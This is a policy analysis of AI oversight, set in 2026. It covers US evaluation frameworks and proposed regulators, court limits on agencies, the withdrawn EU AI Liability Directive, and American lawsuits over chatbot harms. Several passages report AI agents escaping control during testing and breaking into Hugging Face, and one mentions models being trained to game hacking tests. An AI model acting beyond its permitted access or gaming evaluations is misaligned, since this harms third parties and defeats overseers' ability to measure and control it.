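Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* says the framework was expected to include a way to decide which models it covers, along with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. Companies without an invitation didn't know what it contained. It was also unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to the models, or whether they would include any foreign governments.

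The White House gave no public reason for the secrecy and did not answer when Semafor asked for one. The best security argument has to be inferred from the executive order, which classifies the process for measuring how well models can hack. A published hacking test could show attackers which abilities the government doesn't check for, and a developer could train its model to do well on the test. Those are good reasons to hide the questions and some of the results, but much weaker reasons to hide which models the framework covers, how long a review takes, or what happens when officials and a company disagree. Tax authorities, for example, publish the rules on what people owe without revealing how they choose whom to audit.

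Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Formally, it isn't a licensing regime, because no company has to take part and nothing public gives officials the power to refuse a release. The objection is persuasive because of what had happened to Anthropic in June.

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June against Fable 5 also covered a second model, Mythos 5, and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. The department and the company then negotiated privately for 18 days and agreed to terms that included partially restoring Mythos 5. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office says that the government did not disclose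 its security concern at the time, and that later accounts described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Any developer that watched this has a strong reason to submit its next model, regardless of what the framework is called.

Thierer's phrase may even understate the problem, because an actual licensing law normally includes published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. In early August five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards and unpredictable oversight, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. In September groups from both left and right asked the White House to release the framework. The secrecy could also undermine the reviews. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

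### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISI. If CAISI's budget is an eighth of the institute's, the institute has roughly $80 million a year. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025), who argues against a central government regulator, accepts that by most accounts both the British and American institutes hired able experts.

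But the institute has no statutory authority to demand a model, so it could not penalise Anthropic for legally declining to submit its latest one in September 2026. Semafor reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models. The same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside organisation of its own choosing, apparently METR, which had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI.

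The voluntary system still has some value despite one refusal, since the institute had tested earlier models by agreement. But a tester that needs a company's consent is least useful when the company wants to hide something. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

A British law could require developers to test a model before selling it in Britain, but a developer might respond by releasing it there late or not at all. The United States has more leverage because most of the leading developers are based there and could hardly give up their home market.

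### Three designs for a stronger body

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to put an AI evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Their bill, S. 2938, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could release such a model, even as open source, unless its developer took part in the programme, and the penalty for a violation would be $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A full licence would go further by requiring the model to pass the evaluation.

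In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that his chamber wouldn't act before the elections, and the president was dismissing talk of an AI takeover as a hoax.

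Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, proposed a bill that would have required developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. His later Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models before release. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. The same day, AI executives were at the White House for the president's accord, and Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

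The third design comes from industry. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers pay for an independent body to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Testing would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of release in the United States.

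Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. A White House official said the plan was one of several under consideration, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed setting up a standards body together.

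| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Warner's AI Safety Board | FINRA-like body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | No release unless the developer takes part; $1 million a day for violations | Access to models before release | Voluntary tests at first, perhaps compulsory later |
| Funding | Presumably annual appropriations | Presumably annual appropriations | Industry |
| Independence | Run by a cabinet secretary | Separate from the companies, but probably not from the president | Private; under the SEC in the Treasury's version |
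| Speed | Must start within 90 days of enactment; ends after seven years unless renewed | Needs a new law; blocked in September | Voluntary tests could start without a new law |

The FINRA-like body's main strengths are speed and funding, because companies could set it up and pay for it without waiting for Congress. Its main weakness is its dependence on industry. In their September letter, ARI (2026) and its allies insisted that the government, not AI companies, set the standards, and an industry-funded body would meet that demand only if an agency had to approve its rules. The Senate bills would instead give the government real powers over developers, but each needs votes that its sponsors couldn't find in 2026.

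The FRONTIER Act would instead give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a Department of AI and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### What the courts would allow

Any of these bodies would use power delegated by Congress, and the Constitution limits how Congress can delegate. Since J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928), a statute has had to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it makes rules. The test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing it only in 1935, and in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) it upheld a broad power to charge telephone companies for subsidised service. A law requiring a regulator to prevent catastrophic risk, defined in deaths and dollars as in California's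 SB 53, would very likely pass this test.

A regulator that relied on old statutes would face greater legal obstacles. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court refused to read sweeping power over the electricity industry into vague language in an older law. It required clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. Under that ruling, the Commerce Department would struggle to justify licensing AI models under a general power to promote standards.

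Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) limits a regulator's power to interpret a new law after it passes. For forty years, under a case called Chevron, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Loper Bright ended that, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If a regulator read the FRONTIER Act's undefined term "loss of control" to cover agents in a test, a developer could ask a court to decide for itself whether the term covers them. Congress can avoid much of the problem by defining its terms or expressly telling the agency to define them, which Loper Bright still permits. That takes foresight, since the incidents that matter in three years may not resemble those of 2026.

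Congress now has a much harder time making a regulator independent of the president. It used to protect regulatory commissioners by letting the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in Humphrey's Executor (1935). President Trump still removed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, and she sued.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The president can now remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains.

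The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate decision that day, Trump v. Cook. In an earlier order, Trump v. Wilcox (2025), the Court had called the Federal Reserve "uniquely structured" and linked it to the national banks of the country's first decades. An AI board would struggle to claim the same treatment because no AI agency has a comparable history.

After Slaughter, fixed terms and a board with members from both parties would not stop a president from dismissing anyone who blocked a favoured company's model. The ruling also affects the FINRA-like plan, because the president can now presumably dismiss the SEC commissioners who would supervise the new body. Congress could still require a regulator to publish its findings, or to send them to Congress and the White House at the same time. This would make interference easier to see, though it wouldn't protect anyone's job.

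Courts also limit private regulators, which can help enforce the law only if a government agency stays in charge. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA, a private body, from using a fast procedure to expel a brokerage before the SEC had the chance to review the expulsion. The court held that FINRA was probably exercising government power without supervision. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion, so FINRA's other work continued.

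A private AI body that could keep a model off the American market would hold a very similar power. To be legally safe, the law would have to let an agency review each ban before it took effect. That review would slow a design whose main attraction is speed, and the agency would need its own AI experts, which the SEC was not set up to employ. Purely voluntary tests avoid the Alpine problem because a company that dislikes the result can leave. The problem would therefore arise when Hassabis's body became compulsory.

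### Staff, capture and overlapping agencies

Government pay and slow hiring deter the people a regulator needs. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is also in private hands. The British institute's record shows that a public body can still recruit well when it has money and interesting work. CAISI has offered less of both since its budget fell behind the British institute's and it lost two directors and the right to publish.

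A regulator that does find experts may still adopt the industry's views, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery. Ball explains that in technical fields the companies know far more than their regulator, so officials get used to deferring to them. CAISI is vulnerable to capture because the companies it tests can stop cooperating. At the August briefings, selected companies, including Nvidia, also privately discussed rules that the public couldn't read. Industry funding would create a different risk, though fees fixed by law would be safer than contributions a company could withhold.

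The third practical problem is that too many offices already share the work. Congress created the National Cyber Director's office in 2021 to oversee the government's response to new cyber threats, but Lawfare found it unclear whether that office was driving the response to Anthropic's Mythos. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which works with companies on network defence, played a smaller role after heavy staff cuts. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom to contact about threats (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

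The Treasury runs Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse launched in July for finding and fixing software flaws with AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, became the president's AI coordinator in October. When the June executive order came out, some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo.

A new agency would not clear this up by itself. Congress would also have to take duties away from departments that want to keep them, and each department has supporters on the committee that oversees it. Otherwise, companies would have to deal with the new regulator in addition to the existing ones.

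### The case against a central regulator

Ball's main political argument is that a single AI agency would give every group that AI threatens one place to push for restrictions on it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all lobby the agency for rules that protect their jobs, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI system's work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

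He also doubts that a government agency would do the job well. Officials are slow to adopt new technology, and overseeing AI will probably require using it. Congress might underfund even a popular agency. He gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces chip export controls with old computer systems and too little funding despite support from both parties. Companies may also be unwilling to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

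Ball wants several competing private bodies instead of an agency monopoly. The government would authorise and supervise them, and developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

Later events support some of this argument. CAISI is underfunded, as he predicted, and the order to stop publishing gives companies and the public a reason to distrust a government tester. The chokepoint argument is weaker against a regulator limited to catastrophic risk, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, because a bar association would have little to gain from lobbying an office that studies cyberattacks and biological weapons. The danger would return if Congress later widened the agency's remit, so the limit would need to be in the statute.

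Ball recognises that private bodies could compete by lowering their standards, and his safeguards rely on the government withdrawing its authorisation from those that do poor work. Officials need enough expertise to recognise poor work before they can do that. His plan therefore also needs a competent public agency, though a smaller one than a regulator that runs every test itself. An opt-in scheme also leaves out any developer that would rather risk being sued.

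In June 2026, the US government imposed emergency restrictions on Anthropic even though the country had no AI regulator. Hassabis cited the restrictions as a reason to want predictable procedures and expert review. An opponent of central regulation could accept that argument and still prefer his proposed private body to a government regulator, but the SEC or another agency would have to be able to overrule it.

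## The European Union's withdrawn AI liability directive

A liability rule doesn't need a specialist regulator, because injured people enforce it themselves in the ordinary courts. But they have to prove their case, and the European Commission feared that AI would often make this too difficult. On 28 September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive to make proof easier. National governments never agreed on the text, and the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. A directive on defective products, proposed on the same day as the AI Liability Directive, became law, but it covers fewer kinds of harm.

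### What an injured person has to prove

In most European countries, someone who sues for compensation usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault, that they suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. According to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the text of the proposal, AI makes the last part harder because it adds a step. A developer's carelessness affects what the system produces (its output), and the output then causes the damage:

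fault → output → damage

The claimant usually can't see how the system works, and several companies may have helped to build and run it. Finding out whom to sue can be expensive. The AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to keep detailed records, but it gives injured people no right to see them.

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Consumer organisations also supported strict liability, combined with compulsory insurance, but most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation thought it disproportionate. The Commission chose a milder approach, in which claimants would still have to establish fault but would get more help in doing so. After five years, the Commission would review whether strict liability was needed.

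### Disclosure and the presumption of causation

The proposal's first tool was court-ordered disclosure of evidence, which applied only to high-risk systems:

1. The injured person asks the developer or user of the system for the relevant evidence.
2. If the company refuses, the injured person asks a court to order disclosure, with enough facts to make a claim plausible. They can do this before suing.
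3. The court orders the company to hand over what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
4. If a defendant disobeys the order during a lawsuit, the court presumes that it broke the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant can still present evidence to the contrary.

The second tool was a presumption of causation, which covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant had to establish that the defendant had broken a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage, and prove that the output had caused the damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. The court would then presume that the fault had caused the output unless the defendant disproved it.

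For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, it would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

### A rejected loan application

Suppose Maria applies for a loan and the bank's software rejects her because of a low credit score. She borrows elsewhere and pays €3,000 more in interest. She suspects that the developer trained the software on data with too few recent immigrants like her. Not every country's law compensates this kind of financial loss, but assume that hers does.

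| Maria must establish | Ordinary fault rules | With the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer broke a duty by using poor data | She has to prove it, probably without the training records | A court can order the developer to produce the records, and can presume the breach if it disobeys |
| The poor data caused her low score | She needs an expert to analyse a system she can't access | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely |
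| The low score caused her loss | She has to prove it | She still has to prove it |

The developer could rebut the presumption by retraining the system on better data and showing that Maria's score was still too low for the loan. Without the directive, her claim might fail before the developer had to rebut anything. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a company keep its credit-scoring formula secret, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

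The result could change if a loan officer made the final decision, because the proposal excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such cases are no harder to prove than cases without AI. Belgium objected that companies could escape the rules by having staff "rubberstamp" the software's advice. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts might have prevented this by following the EU Court of Justice's Schufa ruling on credit scores and treating a decision as the system's own if the system's advice had substantially shaped it.

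### Why the proposal failed

Work on the proposal paused while the EU finished the AI Act. When it resumed in 2024, governments sent written comments, which appear in the Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024). Belgium thought the proposed system was too complicated for the small benefit to victims. It gave the example of the duty to monitor an AI system in use. Belgium argued that monitoring mostly begins after the AI system has produced an output, so a failure to monitor could hardly have caused that output, and the presumption that it did would be easy to rebut.

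The Czech government said it couldn't judge whether the rules were necessary because it had no experience of such cases. It also feared that new fault-based rules would draw attention away from the several forms of liability without fault already in Czech law. Denmark wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems, while Belgium asked why victims of other systems should have less protection, so an amendment that satisfied one would have made the text worse for the other.

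Bertuzzi reported in October 2024 that France was leading the opposition (*France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*). At a meeting on 11 November, many governments said they saw no added value in the proposal, and France, Italy and Denmark pushed hardest to end it (Bertuzzi, *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*, 2024). Those three countries have about 30% of the EU's population. Blocking a directive takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population, so the opponents needed few more allies.

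Axel Voss, a German conservative, was the Parliament's rapporteur (the member responsible for steering the proposal). In January 2025 he published a timetable for the proposal, which he hoped to have adopted by February 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). Three weeks later, on 11 February, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" and promised to consider another proposal or a different approach, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025).

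The announcement followed a Paris summit where the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI rules. According to Verfassungsblog, this may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. The governments' comments from the previous autumn support the second point. But the Commission could only predict that the proposal would fail, because the Parliament hadn't yet voted and Poland, which then chaired the governments' negotiations, was willing to continue.

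In April, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave two more reasons for withdrawing the directive. She wanted to put the AI Act fully into effect before proposing new rules, and she preferred regulations because countries apply directives differently (Euronews, 2025). The Commission had chosen a directive in 2022 so that each country could fit the rules into its own liability law. Governments that disliked the directive would probably like a regulation even less.

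ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that some in industry welcomed the withdrawal as tidying up overlapping AI rules, while critics called it a "strategic mistake". According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Voss had acknowledged in 2024 that the proposal overlapped with the product rules, but he thought enough gaps remained to justify it. His adviser Kai Zenner later argued that a clear route to compensation would help people trust European AI, and that this trust would help to sell it (Simmons & Simmons, *AI Liability Directive*, 2025). In April, civil society groups urged the Commission to start on new liability rules (Kroet, *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say*, 2025).

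The Parliament was divided too. On 20 May its Internal Market Committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted the committee's opinion, wanted to see the effects of the new product rules first. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, also criticised the proposal but recommended strict liability instead.

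The Commission formally withdrew the proposed directive on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The directive that survived makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The final text from the Council of the EU (2024) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

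Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Unlike the withdrawn proposal, this directive doesn't limit disclosure to high-risk AI. Courts can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), which should help claimants who would otherwise receive thousands of pages of technical logs.

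A court must presume that a product is defective in any of these cases:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred
- the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

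The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. The old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence for a defect caused by its own software updates, or by a missing security update, while the software is still under its control. This matters for AI because many companies run their models on their own servers and change them often.

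The "development risk" defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may rely on it often, since their models can behave in ways that nobody predicted. But the defence fails if the most advanced knowledge of the time would have revealed the defect, even if the company didn't have that knowledge. Countries can also restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

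### Which countries have adopted it

All 27 member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's law took effect on the day of the deadline, according to Hesse (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, so at least four countries finished on time. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

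The delay matters to victims because they generally can't rely on a directive in a lawsuit against a private company until their country has adopted it. Until then, courts apply existing national law, interpreting it as far as possible to fit the directive. The new rules also cover only products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to earlier software.

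### The gap between the two directives

Maria's €3,000 is "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without an injury or damaged property. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover it, even if the credit software was defective. The same problem arises with AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the directive makes sellers of agents liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

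Discrimination is also outside the directive unless it causes a kind of damage that the directive covers, such as a diagnosed psychological illness. The withdrawn proposal would have made it easier to sue over a biased recruitment system, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*. Other laws fill part of this gap. Under EU law on sex discrimination in goods and services, for example, the defendant must disprove discrimination once the claimant presents facts that suggest it. A rejected applicant may still need the company's records to find those facts.

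Companies can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, even if defective AI damages their equipment. The directive is also aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so if a bank misuses software that works properly, its customers have to rely on fault-based claims under 27 national laws, which differ on evidence and on which losses count. The AI Act doesn't solve this, because its fines don't compensate anyone.

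Opponents of the proposal doubted that the gap was important, since there were so few court cases. But the lack of cases is weak evidence, because there would also be few if victims couldn't afford to prove their claims.

### The calls to bring it back

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 revived the argument. On 22 October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act was already a full set of rules.

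Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, defended the withdrawal. He said the Commission had supported the directive but there was "big reluctance" among national governments (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He also said the AI Act and the new product rules already covered some aspects of liability. Voss called for an international inspection system with liability requirements.

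Bringing back the 2022 text would do little for a victim like Hugging Face. The text's disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and agents in a hacking test would probably not count as high-risk. The presumption of causation might have applied, but Hugging Face would first have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. The kind of law van Sparrentak wants would therefore need to go well beyond the 2022 proposal. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and it would need the support of many of the governments that resisted the milder 2022 proposal.

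## American lawsuits and insurance for AI harm

Of the five measures, only liability already applies to AI developers throughout the United States. Most American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, comes from past court decisions, so a judge can apply it to a chatbot without waiting for a legislature. But judges can rule only on cases that people bring, and by December 2026 American courts had heard many more allegations about AI than they had decided.

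### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show a defect instead of a breach. The defect can be in the product's design or the lack of an adequate warning. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit over a young man's suicide that alleges both kinds of defect.

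Plaintiffs have the most trouble showing that an AI company owed them a duty when someone else caused the harm. Companies must generally avoid creating unreasonable risks, but they seldom have a duty to prevent a stranger's crime. A woman suing over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is weaker if the company's staff saw the danger. Victims of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's advice to report the shooter's account to the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

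To prove a breach, the plaintiff needs a standard of reasonable care, but there is no agreed standard for training or testing a frontier model. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers as evidence that the company had not been negligent. An agreed audit standard would give courts a firmer basis for judging such efforts.

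A design defect is easier to argue when the plaintiff can point to a safer design. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, allege in their complaint that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). For many other failures, nobody can say which part of the training produced the behaviour or what would have prevented it.

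Causation is hard to prove because a suicide or a killing usually has several causes. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed their son's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. One advantage American plaintiffs have over European ones is discovery, a pre-trial stage in which each side can demand the other's documents. If their case gets that far, they have less need of the presumptions of causation in the EU's withdrawn directive.

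The type of damage can also defeat a claim. American courts readily compensate physical injury and property damage, but negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. A company that spends money investigating a break-in by an AI agent might therefore need to sue under a different legal theory, such as trespass.

### Four cases and their stage in December 2026

| Case | Filed | Main claims | Stage |
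|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024, federal court in Florida | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Most claims survived an early ruling; the parties settled in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025, state court in San Francisco | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Pending alongside similar cases |
| Public Citizen and others v. five AI companies | 12 November 2026, same court | Unfair competition | Newly filed |
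| California v. OpenAI | 16 November 2026, same court | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Newly filed |

Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. The defendants filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to end a case even if every allegation is true. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She held that the app was a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). She did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

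In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, so no court will decide that question unless the case is reopened. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms weren't immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Settlements compensate families sooner, but they leave other courts and companies without an appeals court precedent.

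The Raine case may go further. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate it with similar suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex counted 12 cases, and four families or individuals filed more in October. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the company could be held legally responsible.

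California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

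Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but they could be far higher if it counted every user whom OpenAI misled. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices, which could cost the company much more.

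The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road. In November a California appeals court refused to revive nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported. An attorney general has clearer authority than a school district to sue on the public's behalf, but must still show that risky testing is a nuisance.

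Public Citizen and three other nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies heavily on executives' warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include building AI that improves itself.

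A warning that a technology is dangerous doesn't prove that developing it is illegal. California also requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property, although the state's highest court has let organisations count money they spent responding to a threat. Even if the nonprofits meet that requirement, a trial judge may be reluctant to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to restrict.

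### Products, speech and Section 230

Strict product liability developed for physical goods, and courts have been wary of extending it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by mushroom collectors who were badly poisoned after relying on an encyclopaedia. OpenAI similarly argues that ChatGPT is a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Conway's distinction between design and expression is a sensible compromise, but it may be hard to apply to a language model, because the company's design choices shape every sentence the model produces. A family that loses this argument can still sue for negligence.

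The defendants in Garcia also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway said she was not prepared to decide that so early in the case, so the headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* overstates the ruling. OpenAI is using the same defence in a Florida State shooting case, and the plaintiff disputes it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a court accepted the defence, plaintiffs could still sue over design choices such as omitting age checks, but they would struggle to win damages for what a chatbot wrote.

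Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* argues that this protection fits social media better than generative AI, because users write their own posts, while a model generates its own answers. That argument seems right for most chatbot conversations.

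The main ruling so far is Bouck v. Meta, decided in March 2026, in which investors said that Meta's AI tools had helped fraudsters write advertisements for a stock scheme. A federal judge held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta's AI contribution, but the plaintiffs still lost. On the same day, he dismissed a companion suit about Facebook's algorithms promoting such advertisements (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The Bouck ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that Section 230 should cover such tools because the content depends on what the user asks for and the tool works the same way for honest customers.

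The two defences also conflict, because a company that calls a chatbot's answers its own speech has trouble claiming, under Section 230, that someone else provided them.

### Responsibility for an agent's actions

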